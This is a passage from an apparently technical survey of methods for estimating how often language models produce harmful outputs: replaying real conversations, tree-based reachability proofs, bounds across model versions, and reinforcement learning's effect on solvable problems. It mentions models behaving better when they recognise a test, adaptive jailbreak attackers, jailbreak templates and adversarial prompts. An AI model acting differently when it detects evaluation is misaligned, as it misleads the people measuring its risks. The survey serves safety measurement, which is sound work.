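To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay software or its tools. Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

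Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and 99 to 100 per cent of those from conventional tests as evaluations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would therefore distort a forecast from conventional tests much more than one from replayed conversations.

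The simulation cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a run of a million. Eshra and colleagues cite this limitation as a reason for methods that search for rare behaviours in stages.

A developer could combine the approaches by sampling many replies to each replayed conversation, estimating the probability of the behaviour for each conversation, and fitting a line to the highest scores. Neither study tried this, though Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and using weights to correct for the oversampling.

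### When extrapolation fails

**The mix of users changes.** All these forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. If a new feature makes the dangerous kinds of prompt ten times more common, the worst-prompt forecast for 100,000 prompts in the worked example should rise from 0.33 to 0.56, which is the original forecast for a million prompts. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of an outdated mix by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This modest increase applies to ordinary rates in chat, not to the extreme tail or to agents that use tools.

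An attacker who reads each refusal and edits the prompt is not drawing prompts independently from a fixed distribution. A hundred such attempts can achieve more than 100,000 random ones, so the number of prompts no longer determines the risk. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt. The rewordings show how much someone can gain by trying even 25 harmless-looking changes and keeping the best one.

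**A second cause is missing from the test.** Suppose that one prompt in 20,000 contains an unusual file format that makes the model comply 90 per cent of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of containing none of them. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line can fit them perfectly. In the worked example, the line predicts that one prompt in 520,000 exceeds 0.5, but the true share is about 27 times higher. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would almost certainly include at least one prompt with that format.

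When per-prompt probabilities are estimated by sampling, the top ten points are mostly noise, because some prompts look dangerous by luck. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a true probability of 0.001 and the tester samples 100 outputs from each. About 90 prompts will have one hit and about five will have two, so the ten highest estimates will be about five of 0.02 and five of 0.01. A line through these points predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a probability of 0.18, which is 180 times too high. The tester can avoid this by drawing several thousand new outputs for the highest-scoring prompts and fitting the line only to those. Prompts with no hits have no score at all, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

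A tester can look for some of these errors before release by fitting the line to 100 of the 1,000 prompts and forecasting the worst of the other 900. Repeating this with different groups of 100 shows how much the forecast depends on which prompts are in the test. This check cannot reveal a new kind of user or a cause that is missing from all 1,000 prompts. A good result also does not justify using the same line for a different model.

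### Scoring a forecast after release

A forecast can be scored fairly only if the developer records it before seeing the results. The record should include the predicted rate, an interval, the judge, the population of conversations and the measurement dates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used the period from 7 to 21 days after release.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking at them, the team found two mistakes in the baselines. One put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. The baseline therefore needs to be checked and finalised in advance as carefully as the forecast.

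After release, the developer runs the same judge on $N$ randomly chosen replies and counts the hits, $K$. If the forecast rate was $p$, its average loss is

$$-\frac1N\Big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

A lower loss means that the forecast made the observed count more likely. Suppose the previous model's rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast was 20 per 100,000, and the judge finds 60 hits in 200,000 replies, or 30 per 100,000. The forecast is clearly better than the old rate, because its total loss is 21.6 lower. But it was still too low, since it implied 40 hits, and the chance of 60 or more would then be well under 1 per cent.

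The loss should be reported separately for each behaviour, because common behaviours dominate the average. In the GPT-5.4 results, the simulation would have had a lower average loss than the previous model's rates if fabricated facts had been excluded. The ratio between the forecast and the observed rate is easier to interpret than the loss and treats rare and common behaviours alike. Williams and colleagues calculate it from $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ instead of $K/N$, so that a count of zero does not make the ratio infinite.

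A forecast about the worst prompt is harder to score, because a single maximum varies so much by chance. Forecasting how many prompts exceed a lower threshold works better. The line in the worked example predicts that about 14.5 of 100,000 deployment prompts have a probability above 0.1. If the line is right, the number will be between 8 and 22 in about 95 per cent of deployments. Counting these prompts requires sampling each candidate repeatedly, since one reply gives almost no information about a prompt's probability.

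The developer may also change the system because of the forecast. If it adds a filter because the predicted failure rate is high, and users then see few failures, the low rate does not show that the forecast was wrong. To score the original forecast, the developer has to replay post-release conversations through the model without the filter.

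## Formal reachability analysis and how it compares with sampling

An estimate from samples can always be wrong by chance. Formal analysis aims to remove that risk by proving a statement about every output a specified system can give, sampled or not.

The direct way to do this is to list every output and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. Nazeri and colleagues note that the number of outputs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output length, whatever the model's weights. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, put the vocabulary of a modern model at about 150,000 tokens. At a billion outputs a second, a computer would need 39 days to check every three-token output and about 16,000 years to check every four-token output. There are about 10⁶⁶² outputs of 128 tokens. Every practical method therefore examines only some of the outputs and has to account for the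 rest.

### Working backwards through the chain

The first section described text generation as a Markov chain and a behaviour's probability as the chance of reaching a labelled state. Model-checking programs take such questions in a notation called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For an unwanted behaviour the question is

$$P_{=?}\,[\,\mathbf{F}\ \text{bad}\,]$$

The letter F means "eventually", and G in its place would mean "always".

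Each step makes the text longer, so the chain never returns to an earlier state, and a program can find the answer in one pass from the end to the beginning. A finished output gets the value 1 if the judge flags it and 0 if not. Every earlier state $s$ then gets the average value of the states that can follow it, weighted by their next-token probabilities:

$$V(s)=\sum_{v}p(v\mid s)\,V(s,v)$$

In the door-code example, "It is" has the value 0.75, so "It" has the value 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. "Try using" has the value 0.5, so "Try" has 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and "I" has 0. The value at the start is 0.55 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.25, which matches the sum over finished outputs. The intermediate values also show where the risk arises, since the chance of a leak rises from 0.25 to 0.6 once the model picks "It".

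### Trees that keep only the likely tokens

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, made the tree small enough to check by setting two limits. At each state, their program LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches $\alpha$, but never more than $k$ tokens. The remaining probability goes to an end state that represents all other tokens. Unlike top-k sampling, the program does not rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so every path keeps its original probability.

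With $k=2$, the door-code tree loses "Try" at the first step and "can't" at the second. The leaks left in the tree have a total probability of 0.24, and "anything else" has 0.1875, so the true rate must lie between 0.24 and 0.4275.

If the cap of $k$ tokens never takes effect, the tree retains at least $\alpha$ of the probability at each step, and so at least $\alpha^L$ over $L$ tokens. With $\alpha=0.99$, this bound is 92 per cent over 8 tokens but only 13 per cent over 200. Guaranteeing 90 per cent over 200 tokens would require $\alpha=0.9995$. If three tokens are enough to reach $\alpha$ at each step, the tree has 6,561 branches after 8 tokens and about 10⁹⁵ after 200.

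The cap limits this growth but removes the guarantee. If $k=2$ and the two most likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.7 at each step, the tree retains 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent, of the probability after eight tokens, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Gross and colleagues tested outputs of 2 to 10 tokens. In one experiment, several models continued "The player won because" for five tokens, and the program computed the chance that the text would lean towards male or female terms, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $k=15$. For Mistral-7B, the chance was 0.0365 for male terms and 0.0030 for female terms. The larger of the two trees had 260,351 states and took about 13.5 hours to build and check.

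Even if the cap never took effect, these trees could have omitted up to 67 per cent of the probability, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. Both answers are therefore lower limits, and the true values could be much higher. The results table does not give the omitted probability, which a reader would need to compare models. Gross and colleagues correctly treat an answer of zero as verification for the bounded process, but it does not rule out the behaviour in the model itself.

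Kapoor and colleagues extended this approach from word counts to harm in a method called Bounded Continuation Analysis. Their program runs the network on all prefixes of the same length together, which makes it much faster. With $\alpha=0.99$, $k=2$ and a depth of eight tokens, each tree has at most 256 branches for a judge model to label. These trees produced the totals in the first section, which range from 0.002 to 0.211 for four models that never gave a harmful greedy answer.

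A cap of two branches makes the totals hard to compare across models. A model that words the same answers in many ways has more of its probability outside the tree, and so gets a lower total, than a model that uses a few stock phrases. Eight tokens are also only about six words, so the judge has to label a reply from its opening. Some replies open as if to comply and then refuse, so the total is not a proven lower bound on the rate of harmful full replies.

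Kapoor and colleagues therefore compared the totals with sampled rates. They combined 30 harmful requests with 18 jailbreak templates, drew 100 outputs from each model for each of the 540 resulting prompts, and had a different judge label the outputs. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the prompts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Rank correlation between tree total and sampled rate |
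|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.716 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534 |

The association remained when a regression controlled for some requests and templates being riskier than others. This makes the trees useful for deciding which prompts to sample more. The template with the highest total for each request had a sampled rate 2.6 to 7.4 times that of a template picked at random. But the correlations are too weak for the total to replace a measured rate.

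The trees also showed that a model's rank depends on the prompts. Mistral-7B had by far the highest total on plain requests, but under the worst template for each request its total was 0.782, below the two Qwen models' 0.906 and 0.907. All three models gave at least one harmful sampled answer to every request, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that this measure misses differences that are visible in the trees. Those differences might also have been visible in the rates of harmful answers among samples from the same prompts.

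### Proved limits on both sides

Suresh and colleagues compute a range that is certain to contain the true probability of a behaviour. Their program, BEAVER, works most efficiently when a behaviour that appears in a partial output counts as present in every continuation. Giving away a door code meets this condition, but being rude on balance does not, because later text can change whether the whole output counts as rude.

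The program starts with an empty output and repeats three steps:

1. Pick the unfinished partial output with the highest probability.
2. Run the network once to get the probabilities of all its next tokens.
3. Set aside the continuations that already show the behaviour, and keep the others for later steps.

Let $B$ be the total probability of the partial outputs that show the behaviour, and $S$ the total probability of finished outputs that do not. At every point,

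$$B\ \le\ p_x\ \le\ 1-S$$

The gap between the upper and lower limits is the total probability of the branches that the program has not yet resolved. The program can drop very unlikely branches to save memory, but their probability still counts as unresolved, so the limits stay valid.

In the door-code example, with every output ending after three tokens, the range narrows like this:

| Network runs | Latest finding | Proved range for the leak |
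|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | "It is" leads to the code with probability 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.92 |
| 7 | All three refusals that start with "I" end without the code | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| 8 | "It stays" ends without the code | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| 11 | The program has followed every branch that starts with "Try" | Exactly 0.25 |

Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open models with up to 100 network runs per prompt and outputs of 16 to 48 tokens. They called a prompt risky if the program proved that at least 10 per cent of outputs would violate the property. The table shows the percentage of risky prompts for some of the models:

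| Model | Leaked email address | Insecure code | Stereotypes | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Phi-4 | 57.0 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.0 | 40.7 | 60.9 | 65.4 |

Llama-3.2-3B looks the safest overall, but on almost every prompt the program used nearly all of its 100 runs without reaching the target precision. Suresh and colleagues think a tighter range would probably reveal more risky prompts. The same caution applies to Phi-4's zeros, because the program used nearly all its runs there too. A prompt not proved risky may be safe, or its range may be too wide to tell.

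Proving that a behaviour is rare is much harder than proving that it is common. The lower limit rises as soon as the program finds a likely partial output that shows the behaviour, but the upper limit falls only when it finishes harmless outputs. If the most likely token has probability 0.9 at every step of a 200-token reply, the most likely reply has probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. To prove that a behaviour's probability is below 0.001, the program would then have to finish at least 1.4 billion harmless replies. Plain sampling reaches the same limit at 95 per cent confidence with 3,000 harmless outputs, regardless of their length.

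The paper reports that BEAVER found 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky prompts as a "sampling verifier" with ten times the budget, on every task except leaked email addresses, where the two were about equal. But the sampling verifier adds up the exact probabilities of the different outputs it draws, which are tiny for longer outputs, instead of counting how often the behaviour appears. If its budget was 1,000 network runs, it could draw about 31 outputs of 32 tokens each. At a violation rate of 10 per cent, 31 outputs have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one violation, so an ordinary count would usually reveal the problem. The comparison therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that sampling is the wrong tool for assessing risk.

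The two approaches can also be combined. Suresh and colleagues drew 50 adversarial openings at random from a fixed distribution, added each to the same request about email addresses, and ran the program on each resulting prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, 29 of the 50 prompts were risky, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 43 to 72 per cent for the share that would be risky across the whole distribution of openings. For Qwen3-4B, 21 were risky, and the interval was 28 to 57 per cent. The program proves its verdict on each prompt, but extending the results from 50 prompts to the whole distribution relies on statistical inference.

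The judge's mistakes also carry over into the proof, and a judge that checks every partial output has more chances to make one. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless partial outputs, independently each time, it would flag 28 per cent of harmless 32-token outputs at some point. The program would then falsely certify a violation rate of 28 per cent for a model that never violates the property.

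### Lower limits for very rare outputs

A tester who wants only a lower limit on the rate of bad outputs can search the tree in any way, because the exact probabilities of the different bad outputs found add up to no more than the true rate. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, steer the search towards harmful text. The limit also holds when the bad outputs are found by importance sampling or by chance.

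The method first collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model. It averages the tested model's internal activations over each group and takes the difference, which gives a direction associated with harm. The search then scores each partial output by combining its probability with how closely its activations match this direction, and expands the one with the highest score. Half of the budget goes to this search and half to extending promising partial outputs with their most likely tokens. If the direction is poor, the search finds less and the limit is lower, but the limit is still valid.

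The tests covered Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B, with replies of up to 128 tokens and a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful output in any setting, so its Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the probability of harmful output was always zero. The guided search found a positive lower limit in nearly every setting. The largest was about one in 750,000, and the limits for Phi-4 at temperature 1 were around 10⁻¹⁴.

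Without truncation, every output has some probability, so only the size of such a lower limit is informative. A rate of 10⁻¹⁴ would mean one harmful reply in a hundred trillion. Plain sampling in the Phi-4 test left an upper limit of about 0.26, which corresponds to only about a dozen sampled replies. The true rate could lie anywhere between these limits, which are about thirteen orders of magnitude apart.

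These limits also apply only to one decoding rule. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced one Phi-4 limit from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 4 × 10⁻³⁴. In most of the tests, the judge only checked whether a reply contained any of three listed terms. Such a judge meets the requirement that harm cannot be undone, but it also flags harmless replies that mention one of the terms.

### A model small enough to check almost completely

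Tree methods work best on small, specialised models. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, tested a model that turns a description of a manufactured part into a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. The model has four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and there are only 7,840 possible descriptions.

Their program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5 per cent, drops paths whose total probability falls below one in 10,000, and stops after 20 tokens. If $R$ is the probability of all the paths it cuts short, then for any property of finished plans

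$$P_{\text{tree}}\ \le\ P_{\text{model}}\ \le\ P_{\text{tree}}+R$$

The researchers compared versions of the model trained on different shares of the data. Every version trained on at least 15 per cent of the data got all its test plans right under greedy decoding. The average proved range for the probability of a complete, well-formed plan was 0.907 to 1.000 for the 15 per cent version and 0.974 to 1.000 for the 70 per cent version. Both had the same test accuracy, but sampling could depart from the greedy plan more often in the 15 per cent version.

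They also checked a manufacturing rule that shaping comes before cutting and cutting before finishing. For each version, they calculated the share of test parts for which the program proved that at least 90 per cent of sampled plans would be complete and obey the rule. This share was 25 per cent for the version trained on 10 per cent of the data, 97 per cent for the 30 per cent version and 100 per cent for the 50 per cent version. Because the program uses a lower limit on the percentage of such plans for each part, the true shares may be higher but not lower.

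Violations are harder to rule out. From the 10 per cent version upwards, no plan in any tree broke the rule. But even for the 70 per cent version, the program had cut off an average of 2.6 per cent of the probability, so up to 2.6 per cent of that version's plans could break the rule. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Following tokens down to a probability of 0.01 per cent reduced the unexplored share only to about 1.9 per cent, because the rest was spread over very many unlikely paths.

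The same program took nearly nine minutes per prompt, instead of less than a second, on a model that writes chemical formulas and has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The average tree had 13,150 states. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the tree contained no valid molecule, though the model may still be able to produce one. A modern general-purpose model has a vocabulary more than 50 times larger and usually writes much longer outputs.

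### Learned reachability

Some work uses the vocabulary of reachability without giving a proof. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, borrow the backward reachable tube from control theory, which is the set of states from which a system will end in failure. Each state is a vector of the model's internal activations for the latest token. A classifier gives every state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is zero or less if the text so far is offensive, and the value of a state is the lowest score on the path ahead:

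$$V(z_t)=\min_{\tau\in[t,T]}\ell(z_\tau)$$

If $V$ were exact, a value of zero or less would mean that an offensive reply was certain. But the researchers train a small neural network to predict $V$, which can be wrong. They also assume greedy decoding, so each prompt has only one path, and they discard the model's stored computations for earlier tokens, although the next token depends on those too. The predicted value is still a useful early warning, and it detected offensive replies more accurately than two earlier methods on one test set, but a value above zero does not prove that a reply will be safe.

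### What a prompt can reach

The tree methods fix the prompt. Other theoretical work covers what someone could make the model do by choosing the prompt, and its results depend heavily on which inputs are allowed.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten real tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The search succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85 per cent of the time for the 75 tokens that were already most likely without the added prompt. Some short prompts made a very unlikely token the most likely one.

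Each success proves that the token is reachable from that passage under greedy decoding. A failure may only mean that the search missed a working prompt, since a vocabulary of 150,000 allows about 10⁵² prompts of ten tokens. The results also cover only the next token, while a harmful reply needs hundreds of suitable tokens in a row. The paper proves that some outputs are unreachable, but only for a single self-attention layer, which is one component of the network, and only when the layer's input vectors have limited length.

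Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved a much broader result for a different kind of input. They showed that common building blocks of transformers are surjective for almost every setting of the weights, meaning that every possible output comes from at least one input. They concluded that some input can produce any given output of a GPT-style model.

Here an input is any list of real-valued vectors. A prompt can only use the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary, which are isolated points. The vector that produces a given harmful output may lie between these points and so match no text a user could type. The theorem therefore shows that the architecture alone does not rule out any output, but it does not show that a user could find a prompt for each one, or how often ordinary prompts would produce it.

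### Why sampling proves more in control engineering

Engineers also use sampling to find what a robot or spacecraft can reach, and they can learn more from each sample. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) draw starting positions, control inputs and disturbances at random from bounded sets and simulate each combination. They then take the convex hull of the simulated end points, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.

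They prove that this shape converges to the convex hull of everything the system can reach as the number of samples grows. The proof requires that the system responds continuously to its inputs and that the sampling can land near every reachable point. It gives no rate of convergence, so the shape may still be too small after any finite number of samples.

A guarantee from finitely many samples requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. If the output changes at most twice as fast as the input, and every possible input is within 0.1 of a tested one, then every possible output is within 0.2 of an observed one. Enlarging the shape by 0.2 therefore guarantees that it contains every possible output. Lew and Pavone also use smoothness to speed up the search, by adjusting each sampled input in the direction that moves its output outwards.

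Text does not have these properties. Changing one word of a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer, so testing one prompt does not limit what a similar prompt will do. Nor is there a text halfway between two outputs. Even with numerical scores, a convex hull can mislead. In the toxicity example from the section on repeated sampling, the observed scores lay either between 0 and 0.07 or between 0.5 and 0.8. A convex hull would fill the gap and count a score of 0.3 as reachable, although no sample came close to it. Overestimating the reachable region is harmless for a spacecraft that has to avoid obstacles, because it only makes the route more cautious, but it gives a wrong answer to a developer who wants to know whether prompting can produce a given score.

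### Comparing the methods

In the last column, showing absence means showing that the behaviour's probability is below a stated threshold.

| Method | What it covers | Access | Guarantee | Role of the judge | Output length in tests | Can it show absence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | One prompt or a distribution of prompts | Outputs only | Statistical, at a stated confidence | Labels finished outputs | Full replies | Yes, at a stated confidence |
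| Tree with a branch cap | Likely continuations of one prompt | Next-token probabilities | Lower limit for the short text examined | Labels partial outputs | 2 to 10 tokens | No |
| Two-sided limits | All continuations of one prompt | All next-token probabilities | Proved range | Works best if a flag is permanent | 16 to 48 tokens | Only if little probability is unresolved |
| Guided tree search | The harmful outputs it finds for one prompt | Internal activations and next-token probabilities | Proved lower limit | A flag must be permanent | Up to 128 tokens | No |
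| Near-complete tree for a small model | All continuations of each listed input | Next-token probabilities | Proved range | Labels finished outputs | Up to 20 tokens | Only if little probability is unresolved |
| Learned value function | The greedy continuation of one prompt | Internal activations | None | Provides the training labels | Full replies | No |
| Search for short prompts | Prompts of up to ten tokens | Next-token probabilities | Proof for each success | None, as the target is one exact token | 1 token | No |

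For ordinary replies of several hundred tokens, sampling is the only method in the table that can put a useful upper limit on a behaviour's probability. Tree methods are better at proving a behaviour is possible and at finding examples of it. They can also prove a behaviour is rare if the output is very short and the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, as with a yes-or-no decision.

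A proof for one set of weights does not apply to another, because every probability in the tree comes from the weights. Suppose a new version of the office assistant starts with "It" 90 per cent of the time instead of 40, with the probability of "I" reduced by the same amount, and is otherwise unchanged. The probability of a leak becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.55. After eight network runs, the proved upper limit for the old version was 0.29, which is still correct for that version but well below the new version's probability.

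Extending the proof to another model would also require proving that the two models behave alike. If no set of outputs differs in probability by more than $\delta$ between them, the rates of a behaviour differ by at most $\delta$. But finding $\delta$ exactly means comparing the models over all possible outputs, which is as impractical as listing them for one model. The harmful outputs found on the old version are easier to reuse. A tester can add up their probabilities under the new version to get a proved lower limit on its rate of harmful outputs, without another search.

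## Carrying an estimate over to another version of the same model

Developers keep changing a model after they have tested it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), apply reinforcement learning, release a later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved further on in training), or quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Each change shifts the next-token probabilities, so the old estimate describes a version that is no longer in use. Repeating the whole test after every change is expensive, so testers need to know how wrong the old estimate could be.

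### When no output became much more likely

Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the old version's probability of an output and $p'(y\mid x)$ for the new version's. If no output to the prompt became more than $R$ times as likely, then no behaviour did either:

$$p'_x=\sum_{y:\,J(x,y)=1}p'(y\mid x)\ \le\ R\sum_{y:\,J(x,y)=1}p(y\mid x)=R\,p_x$$

This holds for any judge, and averaging over prompts extends it to the population rate. With $R=2$, an old upper limit of 0.001 becomes 0.002 without new samples.

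$R$ grows exponentially with the length of the reply. If the natural logarithm of a token's probability never rises by more than $\epsilon$ in any context, then $R=e^{\epsilon m}$ for a reply of $m$ tokens. Changes in natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a rise of 0.01 nats increases a probability by about 1 per cent. Over 500 tokens, a drift of 0.01 nats per token gives $R=e^5$, or about 148, which raises a limit of 0.001 to 0.148. Keeping $R$ to 2 over the same length requires a drift of at most 0.0014 nats per token.

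For quantization in particular, an engineer might hope to prove a bound on how much a reply's probability can rise, because rounding errors have known sizes. If rounding moves every logit by at most $\delta$, a token's probability rises by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta}$, because the softmax numerator grows by up to $e^{\delta}$ and the denominator shrinks by up to the same factor. Over a 500-token reply, logit errors of 0.005 therefore allow a factor of 148, and errors of 0.05 allow a factor of $5\times10^{21}$, which is too large to be useful. The bound on the errors also has to hold in every context, including untested ones, so measuring the drift on a thousand replies does not establish it.

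Truncated decoding can break the bound even when the drift is tiny, because a token's probability can go from zero to positive. In the door-code tree, "I" has probability 0.55, so top-p at 0.5 keeps only "I" and the code never leaks. If quantization moves 0.06 of the probability from "I" to "It", "I" alone falls short of 0.5, so top-p keeps both tokens and the chance of a leak rises from 0 to 0.48. Under plain sampling, the same shift raises the chance only from 0.25 to 0.29.

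### Why a small average change is not enough

What developers can measure easily is the average change, usually as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_y p'(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p'(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

This is the average, over the new version's replies, of how many nats each reply gained. It limits the new probability $q$ of a behaviour whose old probability was $p$, but only through the inequality

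$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \le\ D$$

Solving it for $q$ gives the highest rate that each divergence permits:

| Divergence per reply | Old rate 0.001 | Old rate 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 1 nat | 0.22 | 0.095 |

A divergence of one nat between two versions over a 500-token reply is only 0.002 nats per token, but it is enough for a behaviour to go from one in a million to nearly one in ten. Rarer behaviours can increase proportionally more for the same divergence. This is because the divergence is an average that weights each output by how often it occurs, so very rare outputs barely affect it. If a behaviour goes from one in a million to one in a thousand and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.006 nats. A tester who draws 1,000 replies from the new version to measure that divergence has a 37 per cent chance of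 drawing none that show the behaviour.

The bound is even weaker if the average is taken over the old version's replies, because a divergence of one nat then allows the probability of the same behaviour to rise to 0.63.

These are worst cases, in which the new version's entire divergence from the old one is concentrated on one behaviour. There is no reason to expect this from rounding errors, but there is from training whenever its examples or reward favour the behaviour, which sometimes happens unintentionally.

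### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

Researchers have studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards more closely than any other change between versions. The model attempts a maths or programming problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers want to know whether this lets the model solve problems that the base model (the version before this training) could not have solved in any number of attempts.

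One reason to doubt it comes from the objective. In the form that Wu and colleagues write down, training maximises the average reward $r$ minus $1/\beta$ times the divergence from the base model. If training reached the exact optimum for every prompt, the result would be

$$p'(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Every correct output becomes more likely by the same factor, which is at most $e^\beta$. With $\beta=5$, a success probability of 0.001 rises to 0.13, while one of $10^{-30}$ stays hopeless. At this optimum, no problem becomes harder either. Real training departs from it, because it sees only a few attempts per problem and because all problems share the same weights.

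Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models solved more when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

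Averages like these can hide turnover. Wu and colleagues therefore matched the results question by question, recording which questions each version solved at least once. They call this set the model's empirical support. For ProRL v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long course of reinforcement learning, the counts were:

| | Base model solved it | Base model never solved it |
|---|---|---|
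| **Trained model solved it** | 2,388 | 48 |
| **Trained model never solved it** | 175 | 793 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model tested, though for some only barely. The curves for single tasks show how a trained model can lose more than it gains and still have better ordinary performance. On a task called leg_counting, an earlier ProRL model solved 28 per cent of questions in one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the base model. After 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved 40 per cent and the trained model 30 per cent. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate in one attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but both versions reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts. On some other tasks, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

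Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses must be noise. If each attempt at a question has a 1 in 4,096 chance of success, and the same model is run twice with 4,096 attempts each time, there is a 47 per cent chance that one run would solve the question and the other would not. But such differences would be equally likely to be gains or losses, so chance alone cannot explain why losses are almost four times as frequent as gains.

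### Resampling the apparent gains

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined the apparent gains by comparing 20 released models with the versions they started from, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. Each version had eight attempts per problem. On a set of physics problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, 18 of these pairs produced 128 cases in which the trained model succeeded while the earlier version finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. The reverse happened in 153 cases.

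Eight failures are weak evidence, since they leave an upper limit of 0.31 on the success probability. For four of the earlier versions, Yang took 121 problems that only the trained models had solved and drew 56 more samples per problem from the earlier version. The earlier version solved 87 of them. Of the remaining 34, 22 were no longer exclusive wins when both versions ran again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, such as 0.000225 g instead of 0.225 mg, which left three. Yang then read another 23 wins without resampling and found two more that held up, for a total of 5 out of 144.

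Part of the improvement came from the length limit. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the version before ProRL v2 finished 45 per cent of its physics solutions, and ProRL v2 finished 99 per cent. An unfinished solution scores zero, so training can raise the score by shortening the reasoning without improving it. On problems where the trained models did better at a limit of 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the earlier versions scored 0.44. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the earlier versions scored 0.80 on the same problems. A comparison of two versions at one length limit may therefore not hold at another.

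Yang counts a problem only if the earlier version finished all eight attempts. For 13 of the models, this rule excludes 72 cases in which the trained model succeeded and the earlier version never did but left at least one attempt unfinished. With 64,000 tokens, the earlier versions solved only 6 of these. Yang replies that a language model reading the earlier versions' samples nearly always found the decisive step somewhere in them. That is relevant to whether training adds knowledge, but estimating which outputs a model can reach requires the probability of the complete solution, because a model can write the right step and then abandon it.

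### Lucky guesses

More attempts also mean more chances to be right by accident. Qu (2026) warns about this in *Primitives and Paths* for tasks with few possible answers. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. On a yes-or-no question, ten guesses nearly always include the right answer. The answer in leg_counting is a short number, so the base model's lead at high numbers of attempts needs checking for accidental successes.

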